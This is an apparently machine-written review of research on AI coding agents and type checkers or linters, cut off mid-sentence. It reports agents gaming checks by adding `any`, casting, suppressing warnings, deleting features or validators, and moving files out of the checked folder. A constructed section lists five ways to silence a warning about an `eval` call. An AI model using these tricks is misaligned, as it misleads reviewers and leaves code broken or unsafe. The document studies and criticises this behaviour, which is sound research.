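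| Method | Exact matches with developers' types | New mypy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72% | 4,186 |
| Model with information about related code | 81% | 3,478 |
| Model with mypy's feedback | 81% | 659 |
| Model with both (PyTIR) | 84% | 554 |

The type checker's feedback clearly helped here. Errors fell partly because mypy both guides the process and counts the errors, and because `Any` removes a conflict without resolving it. But the share of exact matches, which mypy doesn't calculate, also rose by nine points with its feedback. Both measures concern types, so they can't show whether the annotated projects still ran correctly.

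Some annotations fail simply because they name a type that isn't available in that file. Two of the older tools in the comparison together introduced 2,713 of these errors. Before version 3.14, Python normally evaluated annotations while loading the code, so an unknown name in a function's declaration could also stop the program from starting.

Models can choose plausible types for each function and still produce annotations that conflict with each other. In *TypyBench*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 annotate 50 projects one file at a time. The models wrote the types in separate files that Python doesn't run, so the annotations could contradict each other without breaking the program. The similarity score in the table gives partial credit for types that support many of the same operations as the correct type.

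| Source of the annotations | Similarity to developers' types | Missing annotations | Mypy errors per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.79 | 11.9% | 127 |
| Grok-2 | 0.79 | 12.9% | 190 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.80 | 11.5% | 215 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 9.9% | 366 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.36 | 50.8% | 188 |
| Original developers | – | – | 142 |

The four larger models have almost the same similarity scores, but GPT-4o's annotations caused nearly three times as many errors as Claude's. Llama-3-8B caused relatively few, probably because half of its annotations were missing and a missing annotation can't conflict with anything.

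More context reduced the contradictions. When GPT-4o was given a whole project at once, total errors across three small projects fell from 107 to 19, but its similarity score fell sharply in two of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble producing every annotation in such a long answer, so some of the drop in errors may again come from missing types.

### Three ways to clear a warning about a missing value

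Many type errors concern values that may be absent, which Python represents as `None`. In this constructed example, `find_order` returns `None` if the order doesn't exist:

```
def shipping_cost(order_id: str) -> float:
    order = find_order(order_id)
    return order.weight * 2.5
```

Mypy correctly warns that `None` has no attribute `weight`. Each edit in the table clears the warning, but they treat a missing order differently.

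| Edit | Result for a missing order |
|---|---|
| `order = cast(Order, find_order(order_id))` | Crashes on the last line, as before |
| `assert order is not None` | Stops with an error at the check |
| `if order is None: return 0.0` | Reports that shipping is free |

A cast makes the checker treat a value as having a certain type. It doesn't convert or test the value, so the original fault remains and the checker no longer reports it. For this kind of warning, mypy suggests an assertion, which makes the assumption explicit and stops the program if it's false. The guard that returns zero looks the most careful of the three but is the most dangerous, because the program keeps running with a wrong price. Returning zero could be right elsewhere, such as in a function that counts a customer's orders.

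`Any` hides even more errors than a cast to a specific type. An example in mypy's *Type inference and type annotations* assigns the string `'hello'` to a variable of type `Any` and adds 1 to it. Mypy accepts this, although Python can't add a number to a string.

Human developers also satisfy type checkers by inserting placeholder values. *PyTy* (Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel, 2024) examined 125 type-error fixes in public projects and found that developers commonly added a value of the type named in the error message, such as `return -1` in a function that should return an integer. That is a good fix only if the calling code treats −1 as a failure.

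### When the type checker is the only test

Chow and colleagues also built a repair system, PyTy, around a small language model trained on earlier fixes. For each type error, the model proposed up to 50 edits, and the system offered the first one that removed the error without causing new ones. On 281 real errors, PyTy found such an edit for 85.4% of them and reproduced the developer's own fix for 54.4%. GPT-4, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, reached 39.1% and 26.4%. Current models are far more capable, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the way they change with the number of attempts is still informative:

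| Edits considered per error | Error removed | Developer's fix reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| 50 | 85.4% | 54.4% |

As PyTy made more attempts, the share of its fixes that passed the type checker rose twice as fast as the share that matched the developers' fixes, and the gap between them grew from 13 to 31 percentage points. Not every fix in that gap is broken, because a fix can differ from the developer's and be just as good, and Chow and colleagues give an example. But an agent that keeps editing until its code passes the type checker is running a similar search, and each extra attempt is another chance to find an edit that passes for the wrong reason.

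They also print a harmful fix. The original code replaces a global variable, `Bot`, with a new user object:

```
if self is Bot:
    Bot = new
```

The type checker reported an error because `Bot` should hold a `BotUser`, while `new` had the more general type `User`. The developer added an assertion that `new` is a `BotUser`. PyTy instead changed the second line to `new_Bot = new`. The error disappears because the new variable has no declared type, but the program never updates `Bot`. Chow and colleagues suggest also running the project's tests on proposed fixes.

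Developers nevertheless found many of PyTy's fixes useful. Chow and colleagues submitted 30 to public projects, and the maintainers had accepted 20 and closed four when the paper was written. In two of the closed cases, the maintainers preferred casts and run-time checks to changing the annotations.

### How often agents use escape hatches

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests from coding agents with 269 from humans, all of which changed types in TypeScript code. The agents' pull requests added `any` an average of 2.16 times each, compared with 0.24 times for the humans'. Agents also used more non-null assertions and more type assertions, TypeScript's equivalent of casts.

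The agents' average is nine times the developers', but the two differ by only about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.32). That implies a standard deviation of around six additions per pull request, so a minority of pull requests with many additions probably account for much of the agents' average. The ninefold difference therefore doesn't mean that a typical agent adds `any` nine times as often as a typical developer.

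Cursor added 2.46 `any` types for each one it removed, and OpenAI Codex added 2.34. GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. The agents may have worked on different projects and tasks, so these ratios aren't a fair ranking.

Pull request size could explain part of the gap between agents and humans, because the comparison doesn't adjust for it. The agents used more of every advanced type construct that Lee and colleagues counted, including desirable ones, averaging 5.5 to 6.7 different constructs per pull request compared with 2.7 for humans. Larger pull requests would produce the same pattern.

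Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. Their data can't establish this motive, because a pull request doesn't record whether a checker's message prompted the agent to write `any`. An agent might also use it because the surrounding code does. The study also didn't test whether the changes caused failures. TypeScript's types are removed before a program runs, so `any` can't break the program directly, but it can let a later mistake go unnoticed.

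They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the humans', and warn that reviewers may be letting type problems through. But most of the human pull requests were apparently still undecided, since projects had rejected just 2.6% of them, compared with 42.6% of the agents'. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 91% from humans and 52% from agents, which is evidence against reviewers being more lenient with agents.

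### Annotating a whole project without changing it

In TypeScript and JavaScript, the removal of types before a program runs also makes it possible to check that an annotation changed nothing else. Pohle (2026), in *AgenticTyper*, used this to add type checking to two old JavaScript projects with 81,000 lines of code and 633 initial type errors. The system ran ten Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents in parallel, and each followed this procedure:

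1. The agent reads the type errors in a file and adds or corrects annotations, which it writes as comments.
2. After each edit, the harness converts the file to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the same conversion of the original file.
3. If the two differ, the harness alerts the agent that it has changed the program's behaviour.
4. If the agent can't resolve an error without such a change, it adds a suppression with an explanation. It marks real bugs for a human to review.

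A final agent deals with errors that the new annotations caused in other files. The whole process took 20 minutes and cost $25, compared with a working day for an experienced developer. It cleared all 633 errors, and the comparison showed no change in the code that runs.

The agents cleared most of the errors without fixing them. Pohle counts 383 suppressions as necessary and another 26 as avoidable, such as when an agent silenced several uses of a faulty value instead of its single source. Many of the necessary ones cover unusual but valid code. The other necessary ones mark bugs that are still in the program, which is reasonable for a system that must not change behaviour, as long as someone reads the explanations.

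Pohle has tested only the first of three planned phases. The last turns on strict checks for missing values, which often require changes to the code itself, such as the guard in `shipping_cost`. Those changes would alter the converted JavaScript even when the fix is right, so Pohle plans to use generated tests or manual checks for that phase.

Pohle also wants to extend the system to other languages, including Python, where the comparison would miss some of the worst mistakes. Removing the annotations before comparing the two versions of `Download` would leave identical code, although one version retries a download 3 times and the other 60.

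## Does a type checker distract an agent from its task?

Pohle's agents only had to clear type errors. Developers usually give a coding agent another task, such as fixing a bug, and it encounters type errors along the way. In 2026 the team behind Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, tested whether those errors help or get in the way. Type checking raised the success rate in code with good type coverage, where much of the code had usable annotations. In code with low coverage it made no meaningful difference, and the agents tended to leave their task to fix type errors in nearby code.

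### The Pyrefly experiments

Pyrefly's *Talk* (2026) is the transcript of a presentation at PyCon US. An attendee's notes, *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026), give more exact figures. The team ran agents on the same tasks with and without a type checker, and measured how many tasks the agents solved (judged by tests), how many steps they took and how long they took.

| | Public benchmark | Internal benchmark |
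|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | MetaSWEBench |
| Code | Django, SymPy, Matplotlib and other open-source projects | Meta's own code |
| Type coverage | Generally low | Generally higher |
| Type checker | Pyrefly | Pyre, Meta's older checker |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus |
| Success rate | No meaningful change | Rose from 79.6% to 83.9% |
| Steps | No figure given | 21% fewer |
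| Time | No figure given | 14% less |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from Python projects, which an agent has to resolve by editing the code. The team wanted to control when and how the model saw type errors, so it built a simple agent for the experiments instead of using a product such as Claude Code.

On Meta's code, the type checker cut the failure rate by about a fifth, from 20.4% to 16.1%. The agents also explored less before finding a solution. According to the attendee's notes, they stopped reintroducing old bugs while fixing new ones, but neither account has figures for this.

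### How old type errors lead an agent away

In the low-coverage projects, the agents worked on import problems, missing attributes and mismatched function signatures that had nothing to do with the assigned bug. In this constructed example, the task is to make the waiting time double with each attempt:

```
class Settings:
    def __init__(self, values):
        for name, value in values.items():
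            setattr(self, name, value)

settings = Settings({"timeout": 30})

def wait_time(attempt):
    return settings.timeout * attempt
```

The class creates its attributes at runtime, so a type checker reports that `Settings` has no attribute `timeout`, although the program works. The right edit changes `attempt` to `2 ** attempt` and leaves the type error alone. To clear all the errors, an agent would have to add a suppression or redesign `Settings`, which other files may depend on.

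Pyrefly tries to infer missing types, as one of its developers, Kyle Into, explained in PyCon DE's *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, so it can report many errors in old, dynamic code even without annotations. The team selected or filtered the errors it showed the agents, but the method isn't described in the transcript, so many of the distracting errors may have predated the agents' edits. Hermes, the agent described in the introduction, hides such errors.

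These detours didn't noticeably lower the overall success rate. They may have wasted steps without making the final patch worse, or the type checker may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The team published no success rates for SWE-bench Verified, so the experiment shows that agents get distracted but not how often a distraction makes them fail the task.

### Whether type coverage explains the difference

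Besides type coverage, the two benchmarks differ in code, tasks, models and type checkers, any of which could explain why only one showed a gain. Pyrefly lists several of these differences as open questions. The most direct test it proposes is to repeat the experiment on the better-typed projects in SWE-bench, or on a new benchmark drawn from typed open-source code.

Few tasks in SWE-bench Verified have much to do with types, so a type checker has little chance to help. Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues also note in *APEX-SWE* (2026) that OpenAI has called the benchmark contaminated because models can reproduce the original fixes from a task's identifier alone, and a model that remembers a fix doesn't need a type checker to find it.

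The gain on Meta's code is also uncertain. The transcript includes neither a margin of error nor the number of tasks. If the runs were independent, each condition would need about 620 of them before a gain of 4.3 points exceeded the usual margin of error. Comparing results task by task could reduce that number, but outsiders can't do this because the benchmark is internal.

Pyrefly's developers have an interest in showing that type checkers help, so their report of no gain on the public benchmark is somewhat more credible.

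### When and how the agent sees the errors

The team concluded that the way errors reach the agent matters at least as much as the errors themselves. It tried several methods:

| Method | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Tell the model that a type checker is available | Generally didn't use it |
| Include errors in the reply to an edit | Often treated them as noise |
| Send errors as a separate message | Responded better |
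| Check after every edit | Stayed on course, with less repeated checking |
| Check once at the end | Never went back to fix anything |

Checking after every edit and sending the result as a separate message worked best. Hermes instead attaches errors to its reply, which worked less well here.

Reporting how many files the checker had examined, and that it had found no errors, also helped keep the models on task. Without regular feedback, they sometimes went into what the team calls "search spirals", verifying their work again after each edit.

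An agent may keep working even after feedback shows that its program is correct. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave agents contest problems along with all the tests. Gemma 4 26B-A4B typically produced hundreds or thousands more tokens after seeing its program pass every test, whereas two other open models produced fewer than a hundred. In one case, Gemma had a correct program, decided it might be too slow, and eventually submitted a broken one.

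Claude and GPT Codex needed almost opposite treatment in the Pyrefly experiments. Claude tried to fix every type error it saw, which helped when the errors were relevant but distracted it when they weren't. GPT Codex kept to its goal and ignored type errors unless the harness forced it to address them. A setup that makes GPT Codex address type errors could therefore distract Claude more. The team expects these tendencies to change, and newer models have since replaced both models it tested on the public benchmark.

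Pyrefly's finding about late checks seems to conflict with its own advice to users. Its setup guide recommends telling the agent to make sure the project passes the type checker before finishing a feature. If the agent doesn't do this reliably, the guide recommends using a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically, to run the type checker when the agent tries to stop.

The hook may work better than the experiment's late check because it can return the errors to the agent and make it continue, but the transcript doesn't describe the late check in enough detail to tell. Into's experience suggests that some enforcement is needed, because Claude rarely ran the type checker when only a skill (an optional instruction file) mentioned it, even if the skill included an instruction to run it every time. Adding a rule to the project's general instructions worked well for Into.

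### A developer who got worse results

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, reported worse results with type checks in the loop. In *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025), he describes how agents writing TypeScript get into trouble:

1. The agent writes code with type annotations and gets it running, even if some of the types are wrong.
2. Once the program works, the agent runs the type checker and discovers errors it made much earlier.
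3. It starts to fix them, sometimes goes round in a loop, and uses up a lot of its context.

Ronacher and the Pyrefly team agree that a late check is a problem. Ronacher's agents spent too much effort on the errors, while the Pyrefly team's agents did nothing about them. Checking after every edit worked best for the Pyrefly team, but Ronacher found that it used even more context.

The number of tokens that type checking adds depends on how much the checker reports. Suppose an agent makes 20 edits, one per turn, and each check adds 1,000 tokens of errors to the context. The model reads the first report on each of the next 20 turns, the second on 19, and so on, for a total of 210,000 input tokens. If each check instead adds a ten-token "no errors" message, the total is 2,100. Frequent checks therefore add few tokens in clean code and many in a project full of old errors, which could partly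 explain the disagreement. Shorter error messages would save tokens, but Krishnamurthi and Flatt found that agents repaired more programs when type errors contained more detail.

Ronacher also blames complicated types. The agents couldn't understand the type declarations in TanStack Router, a TypeScript library, and responded to errors with edits that didn't help. In Python, they had trouble with messages from type checkers other than mypy. They did better in Go, which Ronacher attributes to its simpler types and to a compiler that rejects any program with a type error.

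This is one developer's account of informal tests. It doesn't include model names or success rates, and the models of August 2025 were much weaker than today's. The account is mainly useful for its explanation of how type checking could do harm, which later experiments can test.

### Does type checking make agents slower?

A widely repeated claim is that adding a type checker makes an agent 1.5 to 2.6 times slower. Those figures appear in *Why Dynamic Languages Win for AI Coding Agents*, a post by an AI agent about the benchmark in Endoh's *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (March 2026). Endoh's own figures are slightly different.

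Endoh had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, build a simplified version of Git. The agent first wrote four commands and then added four more, with the tests available throughout. It did this 20 times in each of 15 setups. In two setups, the agent had to write types and satisfy a strict type checker, mypy for Python or Steep for Ruby. The table shows averages for both phases together, except for the length of the finished program.

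| Setup | Time | Cost | Turns | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.6 s | $0.38 | 13.1 | 235 |
| Python with mypy | 125.3 s | $0.57 | 21.4 | 326 |
| Ruby | 73.1 s | $0.36 | 13.0 | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep | 186.6 s | $0.84 | 37.4 | 304 |
| JavaScript | 81.1 s | $0.39 | 13.2 | 248 |
| TypeScript | 133.0 s | $0.62 | 23.5 | 310 |

Runs with mypy took 1.7 times as long and cost 1.5 times as much, so the popular version of the claim seems to report the cost increase as the slowdown. Runs with Steep took 2.6 times as long overall, 3.2 times as long in the first phase and 2.0 times in the second. Endoh suggests that Claude may be less familiar with Steep than with mypy.

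The type checkers themselves probably took little of the extra time. Python runs averaged about 5.7 seconds per turn without mypy and 5.9 with it, and Ruby runs were slightly faster per turn with Steep. The agent took longer because it needed more turns.

The agent spent some of those turns writing types. The Python and Ruby programs were each 39% longer with type checking, and Endoh didn't test a version with annotations but no checker. The ratios therefore measure the added work of writing and checking a fully typed program, not just the effect of showing an agent type errors. On Meta's code, where many annotations already existed, type checking made the agents 14% faster.

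The benchmark was also unlikely to reveal any benefit from type checking. The project was small and new, and every Python and Ruby run passed all the tests with or without a checker. One test ran the wrong program in most of the trials, and two others passed regardless of the value they were supposed to check. The pass rates therefore can't show whether the extra time made the code more reliable.

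The results for the other languages also don't show that types are the main cause of slow runs. Perl, Lua and Scheme don't have static type checking, but their runs averaged 130 to 144 seconds, longer than those in Go, Rust or Java (102 to 115 seconds). Claude's familiarity with a language may matter more than types.

Wu and colleagues compared languages more carefully. They gave five models the same 100 contest problems in four languages and used a statistical model to separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of each problem. The table shows output tokens relative to Python for the three open models.

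| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |

Success rates were similar across languages, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. All five models used significantly more tokens in OCaml than in Python. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile, and some worked out a solution in Python first.

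Java is the best of the three for judging the effect of types. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, has about as much Java as Python but far less Rust or OCaml, so models are probably familiar with Java. Java's cost ranged from 15% below Python's (a difference that could be due to chance) to 34% above it. Java differs from Python in many other ways, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of type checking.

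### Language servers and the cost of finding code

Into advises against getting type errors through a language server, because exchanging messages with it uses more tokens than running the type checker as a command and because errors can arrive at different times. An agent has no standard way to know when all the errors have arrived, so it may act on an incomplete list. Ronacher also found that plain text from the compiler worked better than a language server, which slowed the agent down and filled its context.

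A language server can also find where a program defines or uses a function. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared this with an ordinary text search. The study doesn't cover type errors, but it tests the common belief that a language server saves tokens.

The agent had to name the files that needed changing for each of six issues from the Python library `requests`. Using a language server instead of text search raised the tokens used per successful run by 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 118% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered them by 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three. When the models could choose between the two, they used the language server for at most 6% of their searches.

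The language server was more useful for listing every call to a function. Opus's list had no false entries when it used the language server, but about a quarter of the entries were wrong when it used text search. Both methods found only about two thirds of the real calls, and the language server used 19% more tokens. The server returned only the location of each call, so the agent had to open the files to see the code. For this task, the models chose the language server about half the time without prompting.

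Xu also had Opus rename six functions that several files used. It succeeded every time with text search, 67% of the time with a language server that returned locations, and 83% of the time with one that also returned the surrounding code. In the one rename that failed with the surrounding code, the agent had missed the old name in a comment, which wouldn't stop the program from working. All of these results are preliminary because there were so few tasks.

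*SWE-Master* (2026) reports small gains from the same kind of navigation on SWE-bench Verified. With the language server Pyright, MiniMax-M2.1's score rose from 68.4% to 70.4% and GLM-4.7's from 66.2% to 67.6%. Both models also needed slightly fewer turns. These gains could be due to chance, but they suggest that information about types and symbols isn't distracting in itself, even on a benchmark with low type coverage. The agent requested particular facts when it needed them, rather than receiving a list of errors to fix.

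### TypeScript's low scores in *APEX-SWE*

*APEX-SWE* seems to offer evidence that strict type checking hurts agents. In 100 of its tasks, an agent has to find the cause of a failure in a running system from logs and developers' messages, and then repair the code. Kottamasu and colleagues tested 11 models three times on each task and report these average scores:

| Language | Tasks | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
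| Python | 25 | 27.3% |
| Go | 30 | 20.4% |
| C++ | 10 | 20.0% |
| TypeScript | 25 | 12.1% |
| Java | 10 | 10.0% |

They suggest that TypeScript's strict type checking limits the feedback an agent gets while debugging, whereas Python lets it run imperfect code and learn from the errors. But they also credit Go's compile-time feedback with helping agents, though Go's compiler is at least as strict about types. Ronacher's distinction between simple and complicated types could reconcile the two explanations, but the experiment doesn't test it.

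Each language's tasks come from different projects, so the scores also reflect how hard those projects are. All the Java tasks, for example, use one platform with an unusual programming style that models find difficult. Each language also has only 25 tasks, so one task that every model always solved would add four points to the average, and four such tasks could account for the whole gap between Python and TypeScript. Two of the weakest models, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Instruct, scored higher on TypeScript than on Python.

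The recorded causes of failure don't point to type checking either. Across all five languages, compilation errors made up only 6% of the problems that Kottamasu and colleagues identified in failed runs. Poor handling of logs and other context accounted for 38%, and insufficient verification for 28%.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company's coding agents, suggests instead that a type checker can help. With Claude Opus, the study's measure of how much work needed later repair was 41.7% for changes mostly in TypeScript and 48.4% for those mostly in Python. After the company switched to a weaker model on its own hardware, the figures were 63.3% and 86.8%. The study's explanation is that the TypeScript compiler caught some of the weaker model's mistakes while the agent was still working. Neither gap between the languages was statistically significant,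 and the TypeScript and Python changes again involved different work.

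## Do agents clear warnings by deleting or hiding code?

Agents often delete code to clear a warning, but warnings don't seem to be the main reason they delete it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), three Claude models received lists of rule violations in newly written features and cleared the violations by removing the feature in 17% of runs, compared with 23% without the lists. Hiding a warning with a comment or a setting is harder to measure, and there seems to be no published rate for agents' ordinary commits.

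### Five ways to silence a checker

Suppose Ruff's rule S307, which flags calls to `eval`, reports this constructed function in `app/calc.py`:

```
def calculate(data):
    return eval(data)
```

A real fix would replace `eval` with code that can only do arithmetic. But an agent can also clear the warning by deleting the flagged code:

```
def calculate(data):
    return None
```

It can empty the file, leaving only comments:

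```
# app/calc.py
# Calculator functions
```

It can add a suppression:

```
def calculate(data):
    return eval(data)  # noqa: S307
```

It can loosen the configuration, here in `ruff.toml`:

```
[lint]
ignore = ["S307"]
```

Or it can move the file to a folder that the project's check doesn't cover:

```
git mv app/calc.py scripts/calc.py
ruff check app/
```

The first two edits break the calculator. The suppression and the setting leave it working but just as unsafe, and the setting also hides every `eval` that anyone adds to the project later. Moving the file doesn't remove the danger either, and it breaks any code that imports the file from its old location.

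Some tools leave no record of a suppression. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) gives the example of ai-deep-sast, Cisco's wrapper around Semgrep. The wrapper flags `return eval(data)` but not the same line with `# nosemgrep` at the end, and its reports don't show the suppression or count the hidden findings.

Suppressing a warning is sometimes the right response. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a warning from the SonarQube checker about an unused private field in a Java class. The rule's documentation recommends deleting such fields. But the Lombok library generated the class's constructor from its fields, so deleting this one would have broken the code that called the constructor. A later version of SonarQube makes an exception for this case.

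### Wynter's experiment

Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and left five other pull requests correct. Each pull request added a small feature. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that every new command come with a test.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 (from smallest to largest) worked on all 30 pull requests five times in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs:

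- **No findings:** the agent had instructions to review the pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced.
- **Findings:** the agent had instructions to fix the violations reported by CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave a location and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The agent got a second session if any findings remained.
- **Findings and deletion check:** CodeAssure also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request had added.

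A separate program then inspected the final code and counted a run as "feature removed" if the defects were gone but a new file was missing or contained no code. It counted a run as repaired if the defects were gone and every new file still contained code. Wynter later built the repaired versions and checked that they still had the feature. The last column of the table shows the results of that check. Each row covers 125 runs on the defective pull requests.

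| Model | Condition | Feature removed | Repaired | Repaired, builds and keeps feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | No findings | 13 runs | 28% | 26% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings | 19 runs | 71% | 54% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings and deletion check | 7 runs | 86% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No findings | 31 runs | 47% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings | 29 runs | 74% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings and deletion check | 2 runs | 94% | 90% |
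| Fable 5.1 | No findings | 44 runs | 45% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings | 17 runs | 86% | 85% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings and deletion check | 0 runs | 100% | 93% |

CodeAssure belongs to Wynter's company, CodeAssure Labs. Wynter wrote the scoring rules before any run and published the outcome of every run, but the same team built the checker and the scoring program. The agents also had no build tools, so they couldn't compile or test their changes.

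The findings helped most with rules that the code doesn't reveal, such as architecture rules about which part of a program may import which other part. Without findings, the models repaired the defect in 5 to 19 of the 45 runs that involved architecture rules. With findings and the deletion check, they repaired it in 35 to 45. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, they repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without findings.

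These gains may not carry over to ordinary linter output. Wynter had configured CodeAssure with each project's rules, including the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke, and CodeAssure raised no false alarms on the correct pull requests. Nine free tools with their standard settings, including Semgrep, Pylint and Ruff, together detected only 8 of the 31 defects.

### Do the findings cause the deletions?

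Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the findings separately from that of the deletion check. With findings, the number of runs with removals rose from 13 to 19 for Haiku, stayed about level for Sonnet and fell from 44 to 17 for Fable.

Haiku's increase has a simple explanation. Without findings it left the defect in place in most runs, so it had less reason to delete anything. Among the runs in which the defects were gone at the end, the share that ended with the feature removed fell for every model:

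| Model | No findings | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 18% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 34% | 24% |
| Fable 5.1 | 44% | 14% |

The findings may have discouraged deletion because they stated a repair goal. But the two conditions also differed in their instructions and number of sessions, so Wynter's results can't show how much of the drop the findings caused.

Most deletions occurred when the defect was in a new file. The agents without findings had instructions to fix any problems the pull request introduced, and deleting a new file literally does that. Fable removed the feature in 24 of its 45 runs on architecture rules.

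A comparison with GitHub Copilot's code review also gives no clear sign that feedback causes deletion. After receiving Copilot's comments, Haiku removed the feature in 13 of 72 runs, a higher rate than without comments, and Sonnet removed it in 9 of 72, a lower rate than without them. Dai and colleagues similarly found that security methods that used no scanner feedback often broke programs by removing code.

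A benchmark that checks only whether the defect is gone would miss all of this. It would score Fable without findings at 80% and Sonnet at 72%, although Sonnet repaired slightly more runs.

### What the deletion check catches

The deletion check nearly eliminated whole-file removals for Sonnet and Fable. It also raised the repair rate, counting only repairs that built and kept the feature, by 15 percentage points for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 8 for Fable, though Fable's gain could be due to chance. Fable kept every file, but nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile.

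Nine runs still ended with the feature removed. In six of them, CodeAssure reported the deletion but the agent didn't restore the file. In another, Haiku emptied the file instead of deleting it, a case the check doesn't cover.

The check also misses deletions inside a file. In two Python pull requests, the new feature included a validator, a function that rejects bad data, and the validator depended on an import that broke a rule about the project's layers. The agents could have moved the validator to a layer where the import was allowed, but in some runs they deleted it and kept the rest of the file. The scoring program counted these runs as repaired, and Wynter found the missing validators only by reading the changes. Eight of these deletions occurred even in runs that had both findings and the deletion check.

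### Why Haiku's repairs often failed to build

With the deletion check on, the scoring program counted 86% of Haiku's runs as repaired, but only 69% of runs also passed a later check that the code built and kept the feature. Of the 107 runs counted as repaired, 21 failed that check. When Haiku wasn't given findings, only 3 of 35 failed, perhaps because it attempted fewer difficult rewrites.

Across the three models, 35 repairs failed in this condition: 19 in Rust, 8 in C++ and 8 in Python. In the Python failures, agents had deleted the validators. Most of the others didn't compile. In Rust, for example, agents called functions that don't exist or broke the language's thread-safety rules. A compiler would have reported these errors, so Haiku would probably do better in a normal development setup.

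The findings made Haiku worse on one pull request. The change added a required parameter to a function without updating four existing calls, and CodeAssure reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs with the findings, Haiku fixed only that call and left the other three broken. Without the findings, it fixed the defect in all five runs. Sonnet and Fable always gave the parameter a default value, which fixes all four calls. Wynter's company has since changed the checker to report all four.

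### What the agents did to correct code

The five correct pull requests needed no changes. Without findings, the agents edited the code anyway in 61 of 75 runs, and Fable deleted the feature in another five. Only Haiku left the code unchanged, in 9 of its 25 runs.

In the other two conditions, CodeAssure reported no findings, and the agents changed no code in any run. Their instructions were to fix findings, and there were none, so these runs don't show that an empty report keeps an agent from changing code. An agent given an open-ended request to review the code might have kept looking for problems.

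### Safeguards that disappear without a warning

An agent can also remove a safeguard that no warning flagged, and a scanner may not detect the removal. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had models revise 24 short Python and Java programs ten times in a row. Each program went through four chains of revisions, one for each kind of request: new features, better performance, stronger security or vague improvements. This made 96 chains per model. In a first study with GPT-4o, Semgrep reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains.

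Semgrep missed other losses entirely. Chen and colleagues confirmed three by hand:

- Asked to simplify the code, the model deleted `validate_user_input`, which checked data before it reached a database. The queries still used placeholders, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a problem.
- Asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty `except` block, which silently discards errors.
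- Asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check.

Scanner rules mostly describe dangerous code, so if a model deletes a check and the remaining code doesn't match any dangerous pattern, a scanner reports nothing.

Chen and colleagues then used GPT-5-Nano to compare several gates, which are automatic checks that run after each revision and reject the new version if it fails. The scanner gate, for instance, rejected any version with new Semgrep warnings. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the gates, reviewed the first and last versions of each program and counted security weaknesses, including missing safeguards.

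| Gate | Chains with more serious Semgrep warnings | Chains with more weaknesses in the review | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Scanner | 0.0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner and tests | 0.0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0.0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

According to the reviewer, a fifth of the programs became less secure with the scanner gate, compared with an eighth without it, even though the gate worked perfectly by Semgrep's count.

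Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. Their other results don't support this well. The total number of changed lines was almost the same with and without the scanner gate. The test gate, which doesn't use a scanner, did slightly worse than the scanner gate, and using both gates did no worse than using neither.

A gate could also make losses more common through selection, because it rejects revisions that add a flagged pattern but accepts those that only remove a safeguard. Harmful deletions could then make up a larger share of the accepted revisions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. If each percentage covers 96 chains, the number that got worse rose from 12 to 20, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that a scanner gate fails to prevent these losses is therefore much stronger than the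 evidence that it causes them.

The full system adds a list of safeguards that the model must preserve, which Chen and colleagues call semantic anchors. It works as follows:

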